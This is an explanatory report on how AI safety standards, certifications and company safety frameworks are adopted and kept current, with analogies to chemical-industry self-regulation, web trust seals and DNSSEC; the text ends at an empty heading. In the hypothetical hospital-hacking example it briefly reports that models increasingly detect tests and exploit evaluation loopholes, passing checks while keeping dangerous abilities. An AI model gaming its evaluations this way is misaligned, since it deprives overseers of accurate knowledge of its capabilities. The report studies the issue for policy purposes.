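# How AI safety standards are adopted by implementers and kept current

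## What a safety standard is and who has to act on it

A safety standard is a written, shared specification of what a product, process or organisation should do so that fewer people come to harm. Engineers have long followed such standards when building plugs, lifts and medical devices. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent, and many are still drafts. A standard has an effect only if the companies that build and run AI systems change what they do because of it, and keep up when the standard or the technology changes.

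### Standards, laws, guidelines, benchmarks and patches

Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), formally defines a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shares this definition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) adds that "compliance is not compulsory". In AI the term has to be broader, because some of the most consequential specifications come from the AI companies themselves and no recognised body has approved them.

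Unlike a law, which binds everyone within its reach, a standard is binding only when a law refers to it, a contract names it, or a gatekeeper requires it, such as a large buyer who turns away suppliers that don't meet it. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) notes that people often confuse laws and standards. World Trade Organization rules reserve "standard" for voluntary documents and call mandatory ones "technical regulations".

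The line between a standard and a guideline is thin, since the formal definition of a standard includes the word "guidelines". A workable test is to call a text a standard if an outsider could use it to determine whether an organisation complies. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the United States' standards agency, is a borderline case. It is voluntary, and companies cannot get an official certificate for following it.

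A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It doesn't set a passing score, but a standard can name a benchmark and set one. A patch is a change to software already in use that removes a known flaw. A standard might require a company to issue patches within thirty days, but a patch helps only the systems on which somebody installs it.

### Four kinds of AI safety standard

Technical specifications define a property of the product precisely enough that engineers who have never met can build things that work together. With file formats for AI-generated content, for example, the file carries a record of how a program generated the picture or text, and any program that knows the format can read it. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, with advisers from 30 countries. They list better formats of this kind among the year's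 advances, but warn that fairly simple processing can remove or forge such signals of origin.

Management-system standards mostly cover the organisation rather than its products. The leading example is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. It calls for a company to run a documented process for finding and handling AI risks. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy research centre, says a certificate confirms that the process exists but does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

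Companies also publish their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do if a model crosses a given threshold. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, more than double the number at the start of that year. The frameworks commonly cover tests of dangerous abilities, protection of the model against theft, and responses that range from restricted access to a pause in development. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the next full edition of the same review, describe most such risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

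Codes and harmonised standards get their force from a law. Since 1985, European Union legislation has set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, according to a document published by the European Ombudsman. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the EU's recognised bodies adopts at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to help apply such a law. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with the standard counts in law as meeting the requirements it covers. This is called the "presumption of conformity". An authority that believes otherwise has to prove it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

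The first such standard under the EU's AI Act is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as setting requirements for a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems. (CEN and CENELEC are two of the three recognised European standards bodies.) The European Commission has since published the reference to the standard, and according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a company that implements it is now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. EN 18286 is also a management-system standard in content, so the kinds of standard overlap. But a company cannot simply present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the system that the Act requires.

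The EU has a Code of Practice in place of a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models. Companies can use the code as a practical route to compliance, but it brings no presumption of conformity.

### The chain of actors, and who pays

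Between a discovery about AI safety and a safer system in somebody's office there are usually six parties. Researchers find a problem or a remedy. A standard-setter writes it down as a requirement. A vendor, the company that develops the model, builds it in. A deployer, the organisation that runs the model or makes a product from it, switches it on and maintains it. An auditor checks, and a regulator or a buyer does something about the result. Vendors and deployers are together the implementers, the people who have to change what they do. (EU texts call the vendor a "provider".)

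Universities, governments, charities and AI companies pay for the research, and much of the benefit goes to others. Bengio and colleagues observe that proprietary developers often adopt techniques and safety practices that others first developed on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Economists call a benefit to someone other than the decision-maker a positive externality. This gives each company a reason to leave the work to others.

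Writing a standard mainly takes experts' time. CEN and CENELEC have drafted AI standards since June 2021 in a joint committee called JTC 21, which experts apply to join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission gives grants to the standards bodies, and the EU's StandICT.eu programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts across all of information technology. That is roughly €8,000 each, too little to serve as a salary, so employers presumably pay for much of the remaining time. A firm that can spare an engineer for committee work sees the text early and has a chance to steer it towards what the firm already does.

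The EU has rules against capture of this sort. Its standardisation regulation requires the European standards bodies to encourage small firms, consumer groups and environmental groups to take part, and lets only representatives of the national bodies decide whether to adopt, revise or withdraw a requested standard. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Outsiders still find the process hard to follow. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on the openness of the organisations that draft the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

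Meeting a safety standard takes staff and computing power, may delay a release, and sometimes makes the vendor's product less useful. For example, customers and attackers both value a model's ability to write excellent code, so a vendor that weakens this ability to hinder attackers loses sales. Most of the benefit goes to the people an attack would have hurt, many of whom are not the vendor's customers. The vendor gets a credential, some protection against legal trouble, and fewer scandals.

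A vendor also has to assign responsibility to specific people, because otherwise a requirement can apply to the company without anyone being responsible for meeting it. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published by the Commission's digital department, covers the part of the code that deals with this. A signatory has to name who oversees severe risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who gives independent assurance, and then give these people staff, money, information and computing power.

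Deployers may be banks, hospitals, or small firms with a chatbot on their website. The law sometimes splits one duty between them and the vendor. Under the AI Act's transparency rules, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules*, the vendor must embed a machine-readable mark in AI-generated material, and the deployer must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places or events. The deployer does the integration work and provides the staff time, while its readers or patients benefit. The deployer also depends on the vendor for anything inside the model, which the deployer usually cannot inspect.

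Private certification bodies audit management systems; ISO itself does not inspect companies. The audited company normally pays the auditor, and the company's customers rely on the result. Large companies can absorb the expense, but Bologa expects small vendors to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors. Taxpayers fund the regulator, and buyers who demand compliance pay for it through the price. Pressure from regulators and pressure from buyers can reinforce each other. Mondaq suggests that both groups may come to judge companies by the EU's voluntary code on labelling, which would put pressure even on companies that never signed it.

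### One requirement on its way down

Suppose researchers show that some chatbots can guide a beginner through breaking into a hospital's computer network. They propose a rule that every new model be tested for this ability before release. The rule is invented, but everything that can happen to it has a parallel in practice.

A safety standard may fail before any committee sees it if its test doesn't work. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2026 edition that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could therefore pass the test and still have the ability it was meant to detect.

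The committee has to define nearly every word of the rule. Its members must decide whether a model is "new" if the vendor has only retrained it a little, and whether a preview for fifty chosen customers counts as a "release". The ability to guide a break-in is hard to measure, so they may settle for a score on a benchmark that resembles it. Each choice is reasonable on its own but can make the rule narrower. Reaching consensus is also slow. The bodies writing the AI Act's standards for high-risk systems (those used in areas such as recruitment, credit or medical devices) missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If the members cannot agree on a requirement, they can change "shall" to "should", which turns it into advice.

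The vendor then receives a text that is open to interpretation. Its engineers might test in the last week before an announced launch, when a bad result would be very expensive. They might test the model without the web browser and coding tools that customers will get, or test a version from before the final round of training. They might call the next model an update. They can do all of this in good faith, because a team with a deadline tends to read an ambiguous sentence in the way that lets it finish.

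When a deployer retrains a vendor's model on its own documents and connects it to its own systems, the vendor's test result no longer describes the model in use. If the rule covers only release, the deployer may see no duty to repeat the test, and may lack the skill to do so. The problem is worse with open-weight models because anyone can alter a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

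The auditor may check only for a record that the test took place. Assessing whether the test was any good costs more, and the audit may not include it. A certificate can also cover only part of a company's AI operations, as the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates of companies such as Google and Microsoft do.

The last party is the regulator, which cannot enforce a rule before it applies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that European lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. In general, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the invented rule worked the same way, a vendor could keep selling an untested model for years, as long as it didn't significantly change the model's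 design. A buyer could insist on the test sooner if it knew to ask and had another supplier available.

### Adopting a standard and keeping it current

Even if the rule survives all this and a vendor adopts it, it can go out of date. From 2027 the vendor might test every model with the right tools attached and early enough to act on the result. Meanwhile, attackers might invent methods that the test does not contain, and the committee might be slow to revise it. By 2029 the vendor would be complying in full with a test that no longer measures the danger.

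Companies may also fail to keep up with a standard that is regularly updated. A committee may revise its text every year while most companies ignore every edition. Or a company may adopt the first edition properly but never move to the second, so the systems people use fall behind the current text.

Whether implementers adopt a standard is a separate question from whether the standard and their practice stay current. A company can adopt a standard through a single project, with a budget and a certificate at the end. Staying current takes more work and money every time the threat, the standard's text or the model changes, usually without earning a new certificate.

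## Claimed, certified and working adoption

A company can adopt an AI safety standard in three increasingly strict senses. Claimed adoption means the company has announced that it will follow the standard. Certified adoption means it has a certificate. Working adoption means its staff do what the standard calls for, and doing so reduces harm. A claim or certificate without the practice behind it is called nominal adoption. Only working adoption protects anyone, but claims and certificates are much easier to observe, so most of the evidence is about them.

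### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can legitimately earn certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, and still have an unsafe model. According to CEPA's summary, the documented risk process has to include assigning responsibility, monitoring performance and responding when problems emerge. An annex lists possible controls, and the company selects the ones its own risk assessment calls for. According to Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard does not mandate any specific AI control.

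The standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice. Suppose a vendor records that it finds this risk acceptable and releases the chatbot. An auditor can object if the vendor skipped the risk assessment or broke its own procedure, but the text probably offers little support for objecting that the chatbot is too dangerous.

The company also chooses what the certificate will cover. Before the audit, a certifier may help it settle the scope and judge whether it is ready. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation body, reproduces the rule that this help does not count as consultancy if it has no other purpose. The scopes companies choose vary widely. AWS announced a certificate in November 2024 for four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. Google's covers its cloud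 platform, its office software and the Gemini app. IBM's covers the management system behind a single family of models, Granite, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. A certificate does not extend to the company's customers. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, for example, make clear that a firm is not certified just because it builds on Amazon's certified services.

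Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* describes the two stages of the audit. In the first, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reads policies and other documents to see whether the system is well designed. In the second, which lasts one to three weeks depending on the scope, the auditor interviews staff, watches how they work and collects evidence that the company does what its documents say. The audit examines how the company manages risk, so it might well reveal that nobody held the quarterly risk review, but a different kind of test would be needed to find out that a persistent user can get the model to answer requests it first refused.

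Certifiers come back for further audits. The AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot passed in March 2025 and again in 2026 with no failures and no suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Two clean results might reflect very good management or an undemanding audit, and an outsider can't tell which from the results. Meanwhile the product had changed a good deal. OpenAI's GPT-5 had become the default model, and customers could switch to Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft reviews the security and privacy of these suppliers before it uses their models, but its certificate covers Microsoft's management, not how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

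ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what certifiers need to audit AI management systems competently, dates from July 2025 (ISO, 2025). Certifiers working under the general rules for management-system audits had certified AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft before then. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* now lists the new standard among the documents that apply to certifiers seeking accreditation in the United States.

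Companies tend to describe these certificates more generously than certifiers do. Anthropic (2025) presented its certificate as independent validation of a comprehensive framework that includes rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. Writing for Oracle, Menhinick and Faini (2026) say in *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers* that customers inherit key elements of Oracle's management system. By contrast, EY CertifyPoint's *Spring 2026 Cloud QMS Master Certificate* (2026), which Google publishes, states that it gives no assurance about the certified organisation's performance, because the auditors only look at samples. This certificate covers quality management rather than AI, but it rests on the same general type of audit.

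It is sometimes unclear who holds a certificate. CEPA says OpenAI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table from late July, lists only security and privacy credentials for its products, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards but not 42001. OpenAI may have earned the certificate later or left it off these pages. A customer relying on the certificate should ask to see it.

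The total number of certificates would be a poor measure of adoption, since one may cover a single assistant and another most of a cloud business. The number of accredited certifiers gives a rough idea of the scale. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers worldwide by September 2026. Its British counterpart had accredited its first, BSI, by January. One American firm, Schellman, issued some of the best-known certificates, to AWS, Anthropic and Oracle.

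### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

Most safety frameworks have no certifier, so an outsider has to start by assessing the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does this for 12 companies, using 65 weighted criteria that a team from the research organisation SaferAI based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if its coverage is decent but has important gaps, and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers divided up the initial scoring, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

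Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 (a technology company from the United Arab Emirates) 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The other seven scored between 8% (Cohere) and 18%, and the median was 18%. The scores look worse than they are because Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured a young field against industries with decades of practice. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which may have contributed to G42's third place.

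Their most useful number is what they call the peer ceiling. For each criterion they took the best score that any of the 12 companies achieved, and then combined these best scores with the usual weights. A company that copied every leading practice from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. No company gets near this, because the good practices are scattered. The distance also varies a lot between the four groups:

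| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, advises and checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that a wide gap between the best score on a criterion and the rest points to an adoption problem. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies can copy existing designs. G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, yet nine of the other companies scored zero on that criterion. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. When even the best score is low, they suggest the problem is one of innovation, because there may be no mature practice to adopt. All 12 companies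 scored below 25% on the part of risk analysis that involves stating how much risk is acceptable in terms an outsider could check.

The distinction matters for policy because pressure on companies can close an adoption gap but can't produce a method that nobody has invented. However, a low top score doesn't always mean that no method exists, because companies may have left out or dropped a practice they know about. For example, no company scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, although Stelling and colleagues point to published methods for such a search and to an earlier OpenAI framework that set up a dedicated workstream for it.

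A high ceiling also has a weakness, because it depends on the best passage in any of 12 documents. For 16 of the 65 criteria, that passage came from a company outside the five that led in model capabilities. The leaders may have something to learn from these other companies, or it may be easier for a company to publish ambitious promises when nobody presses it to keep them.

As Stelling and colleagues stress, all these scores assess companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company can score higher or lower than its safety practices deserve. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results) although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Even a promise that a company keeps may be a poor one, because a framework earns credit for including a danger threshold whether or not the threshold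 is set at a sensible level. Some companies have also weakened their frameworks since first publishing them. The median leaves out six companies, including Mistral, that promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not published one.

### Looking for the practice

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what companies do. Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled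 the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of 67%.) Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

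Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. A zero means they found insufficient evidence that a company kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Scores may also be too high, because companies got credit for helpful steps even if they also did things that undercut those steps. The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

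The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but it is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate either and received the points anyway. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, studied 50 widely used image generators and built a tool to detect marks in the images. Only 38% of the generators had adequate machine-readable marking, and 8% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. The EU's marking rules did not yet apply, so these figures measure voluntary practice rather than legal compliance.

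The drop from 84% to 38% probably partly reflects a gap between what companies claim and what they do, but the adoption rate also depends heavily on which companies are counted. The first figure comes from eight large companies, most of which help to steer an industry standard for marking. The second comes from a much broader set of products, many of them apps that smaller firms build on somebody else's model. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that providers often want to offer customers images without any sign of their origin, while large developers have their own reason to mark them, because training new models on AI-generated material can make those models worse.

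Even direct measurement can't always show whether a practice has been adopted or is working. Meta reports that it puts an invisible watermark in its images but doesn't share the model that detects it, so outsiders can't check. Social media platforms also often strip out metadata, the descriptive information stored with a picture, when somebody shares it. The generator's maker would then have adopted the practice, but the person who sees the shared picture would learn nothing from it.

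### Responsible Care and web trust seals

Other industries have a longer record of voluntary programmes, and researchers have been able to compare members with non-members. The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to commit to codes of environmental and safety practice. In the early years, no outsider checked whether they followed the codes, and the association had no real penalty for members that didn't.

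Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US government. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same sector. Firms that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. These results make it hard to believe that the programme was working as advertised, though they don't prove that membership made anyone worse, because the study is observational and the plants reported their own emissions.

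Benjamin Edelman found something similar on the web, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. He studied a privacy seal that websites could display from a company called TRUSTe. He matched a list of about half a million popular sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically downloaded programs from sites and signed up with fresh email addresses to see how much spam arrived. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. He argues that dubious sites gain more from a seal than sites people already trust, so a seal with lax requirements attracts more of the dubious ones. He did not find this pattern for a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter admission requirements.

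The large majority of sites with a TRUSTe seal were fine. The seal was about privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and harmful downloads, so one could object to judging the seal by SiteAdvisor's results. But visitors presumably took the seal as a sign that the site was safe in general, and buyers could make the same mistake with an AI management certificate. Researchers could quite easily apply Edelman's method to AI by giving certified and uncertified products the same tests and comparing the results.

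### When the certificate leaves out the riskiest model

Suppose a vendor has two models, one that drafts replies for call centres and one that is very good at breaking into computer systems, which poses most of the danger. The vendor obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the call-centre product, passes every audit and puts the badge on its home page. Its claims are true, and it has adopted the standard for that product, perhaps very well. But nobody outside the company knows whether it has adopted the standard for the other model.

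The vendor's staff might manage the second model just as carefully and have left it out only to save on audit fees, which would be working adoption without a certificate. Or they might extend the certificate to both models and learn little about the dangerous one, because the audit examines procedures. A wider scope is therefore better evidence of working adoption, but not proof of it.

"The company is certified" is therefore too vague to be of much use. To help somebody decide, a statement has to name the standard, the system and the date. Even these details may not be enough, because certificates often list products, while many dangers come from the model inside. The same model might be used in an assistant that the certificate covers and a programming interface that it doesn't. Business customers can check some of this, since Microsoft makes audit reports and scope statements available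 through a portal and Anthropic publishes its certificate in a similar place. A member of the public who sees a badge is unlikely to look for these documents.

### Nominal adoption as a first step

Even nominal adoption may still do some good. A company that wants a certificate, even purely for marketing, has to put somebody in charge of AI risk and start keeping records, and it knows that an auditor will return. Between its two Copilot audits, Microsoft added a structured way of identifying possible harms before release and extended the certified system from two products to three. This is Microsoft's own account, and the company might have made the same changes without a certificate, but defenders of nominal adoption would predict this sort of growth.

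A written promise also gives outsiders something to hold a company to. Outsiders could point out that xAI had departed from its framework only because xAI had published one. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. They add that loose wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help a company learn, but becomes a problem when regulators and the public want to rely on the framework.

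A public commitment could reduce the pressure on a company to do more. Wang and colleagues warn that it can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. In their study, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%. This gap is weak evidence that commitments lead to action over time, because the first group had only a two-month head start and both groups then had more than 15 months to act. The researchers think it more likely that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

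Responsible Care is some evidence that practice doesn't catch up with promises by itself, since its members had years to close the gap. The association later made outside certification compulsory. This could be read as promises eventually leading to certification, but it took more than a decade and came after researchers had published evidence that the promises alone weren't working.

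## Why implementers adopt late or not at all

Some safety standards cost more than the harm they prevent, and a company that ignores one may be making a sensible choice. Other standards would leave people better off overall, but each company has a reason to wait when it weighs only its own costs and benefits. This can happen because an implementer's interests differ from everyone else's in several ways, and a remedy for one difference may not help with another.

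### Five incentive mismatches

Some safeguards are worth little until many others adopt them. Somebody who signs her emails electronically gains nothing if none of her recipients check signatures. Economists call this a network effect. In *Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, Goldberg (2012) explains that it can lead to "excess inertia", where everyone would gain from a switch but the benefits arrive too late to give anybody a reason to go first. Conversely, newcomers may rush to a new technology even though the switch strands existing users and does more harm than good, so wide adoption doesn't prove that a standard is worth having.

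An externality can also be a harm. When a chatbot helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, most of the loss falls on outsiders. The vendor's incentive to prevent this would therefore be too weak even if it had no competitors and every other company had already adopted the safeguard.

Buyers often can't tell whether work was done carefully, and when they can't, they won't pay more for careful work. Websites, for example, can pay extra for a security certificate whose issuer has checked the owner's business registration. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which visitors neither noticed nor understood the difference between these certificates and basic ones, and the main browsers have been removing the symbols that showed it.

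A vendor that spends an extra month on testing may lose a month of sales to competitors. It might be willing to test for that long if they all did.

The last mismatch is between teams inside the company. A safety test uses the product team's budget and delays its launch, while the legal and press teams benefit if it prevents a scandal. The head of the company could order the test, but has to notice the problem first. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's browser team contacted the companies behind most of the web traffic that was still unencrypted. For many of them, the change is not especially hard but "simply has not received attention".

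### A model of the network effect

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, built a small mathematical model of the network effect. (A protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange data.) Each user pays a fixed cost c to adopt a security technology. The benefit depends on x, the share of users who have adopted it:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

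Here ln is the natural logarithm and M is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted. The benefit is zero when nobody has adopted, and each new adopter adds less to it than the one before. Users can see what others have done, can adopt instantly and lose nothing by waiting, so they adopt only when B(x) is greater than c.

As an illustration, if M = 3 and c = 1.5, then Q is about 19.1, and the benefit equals the cost when x = (e^1.5 − 1)/Q, or about 0.18. Until 18% of users have adopted, anyone who adopts loses out. Everyone would be 1.5 better off if they all adopted, but each waits for someone else to go first. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

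Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 0.5 on anyone who hasn't adopted. A user who adopts avoids the penalty, so the network benefit has to reach only 1.0. This happens when x = (e − 1)/Q, or about 9%.

| Share who have adopted | Benefit B(x) | Net gain from adopting, no penalty | Net gain, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | −1.33 | −0.83 |
| 5% | 0.67 | −0.83 | −0.33 |
| 10% | 1.07 | −0.43 | +0.07 |
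| 20% | 1.57 | +0.07 | +0.57 |
| 50% | 2.36 | +0.86 | +1.36 |
| 100% | 3.00 | +1.50 | +2.00 |

The penalty halves the threshold, but the first user to adopt still loses 1.0. If all users are alike, a penalty below 1.5 therefore has no effect by itself, although it could be enough if 9% of users had another reason to start.

The thresholds depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Ozment and Schechter also discuss Metcalfe's law, under which the benefit to each user rises in proportion to the number of other users. With the same M and c, the threshold would then be 50%, or 33% with the penalty. It is hard to know which curve fits a real safeguard, so the model is more useful for explaining why adoption stalls than for forecasting when it will take off.

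Real users also differ in how much they gain by adopting. A bank may gain enough to adopt early, which may make adoption worthwhile for a shop, and so on. In the general version of the model, adoption spreads if the users can be ordered so that each one gains by adopting once those before it have. Some users may lose by adopting even though society gains. The winners could in principle compensate them, but the gains are usually spread over too many people for anyone to collect the money.

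Technologies that prove who sent a message have an extra difficulty. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that seems to come from Alice. If he doesn't know whether Alice signs her emails, he can't tell whether this one is a forgery. Accepting unsigned emails gives him little protection, but rejecting them cuts him off from everyone who hasn't adopted signatures. As more people sign their emails, rejecting unsigned ones cuts him off from fewer people.

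### Ways past the threshold

Ozment and Schechter describe six remedies. The most forceful is a global mandate, under which everyone must adopt or face a penalty. A partial mandate covers only enough users to reach the threshold, such as government agencies and their suppliers, though it can fall short. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, and merchants did. But in 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, while .com alone had 40 million registered names.

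A subsidy lowers the cost, for example through a tax break or free software. In the worked example, a subsidy of 0.5 would move the threshold as far as the 0.5 penalty does, but the taxpayer or sponsor would pay rather than the users who hold out. Bundling adds something immediately useful, so early adopters benefit before the network grows.

Adoption can also begin inside one organisation that is large enough to get most of the benefit by itself. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. SSH, a secure way to control a computer remotely, spread similarly because administrators who feared password theft could order their own staff to switch. The remaining remedy is for a group to agree to adopt together, but somebody then has to recruit the members and may have to enforce the agreement.

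A standard that succeeds inside organisations doesn't always spread beyond them. IPsec, a standard for encrypting any internet traffic, caught on for the private connections through which employees reach their company's network. Goldberg counts it as a success because it worked with existing equipment and had immediate uses. Ozment and Schechter consider it less successful, because its designers had meant it for all internet communication and its use in private connections did not encourage adoption elsewhere.

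### DNSSEC

The domain name system translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer, but its original design gave users no way to check that the answer was genuine. DNSSEC, which dates from 1997, adds digital signatures. The owner of a domain has to have its records signed, and the software that looks up addresses for users has to check the signatures, so neither side gains much unless the other also adopts DNSSEC.

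In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected that a partial US government mandate, useful add-ons and subsidised software would together be enough for widespread adoption of DNSSEC, though they didn't say how soon. Adoption has clearly risen since then but is still not widespread. Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, scanned 287.6 million domains and found that 5.5% were correctly signed, up from the 0.6–1.0% that other researchers measured in 2017. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) gives 8% for all domains and 18% for the 1,000 most popular, and APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives 7% for 2025.

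Checking DNSSEC signatures is much more common than signing domains, with APNIC and Jantzen and Thomassen both reporting a rate of 36%. A domain owner who adopts DNSSEC today can therefore expect a good part of the audience to benefit. If too little checking were the main obstacle, more owners would likely have signed by now, so cost and effort are probably also holding them back.

The differences between providers suggest that most domain owners have never made a decision about DNSSEC. GoDaddy runs the address records of 56 million domains in Misell and colleagues' data, and only 0.2% of them have working DNSSEC. The share is 44% at OVH and 45% at the former Google Domains, both of which switched DNSSEC on by default. Seven of the 20 largest providers don't offer it at all, and others treat it as an advanced or premium feature. OVH's customers may care more about security than GoDaddy's,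 but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

Those who do want it often have to copy a piece of data by hand from the company that runs their address records to the registrar that sold them the domain. The registrar then passes it to the registry, which manages all domains with a given ending, such as .com. Misell and colleagues found 3.1 million domains whose owners or providers had signed the records but not completed this process, so the signatures provided no protection.

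A mistake in setting up DNSSEC can make a website unreachable, and even a correct set-up used to keep some visitors out. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (Lian, Rescorla and colleagues, 2013) used an advertising network to test more than 500,000 users' connections around the world. For every ten users whom DNSSEC protected, about one, usually in Asia, could no longer reach the site because of a bug in lookup software that the site's owner didn't control. The figure is old and may well be lower today, but it helps explain why DNSSEC got a bad reputation.

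Small payments may encourage adoption. Switzerland's registry gives a discount of one franc a year for each signed domain, and six of the 20 providers that most often publish the records needed for automatic set-up are Swiss. Misell and colleagues attribute this to the discount, but the Swiss registry is also one of the few that act on these records, which gave Swiss providers a second reason to publish them. Automation has been slower for general endings such as .com, which accounts for 42% of all domains, because their registries need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. According to APNIC, engineers have now published common guidelines that they hope will persuade ICANN to approve it.

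### HTTPS

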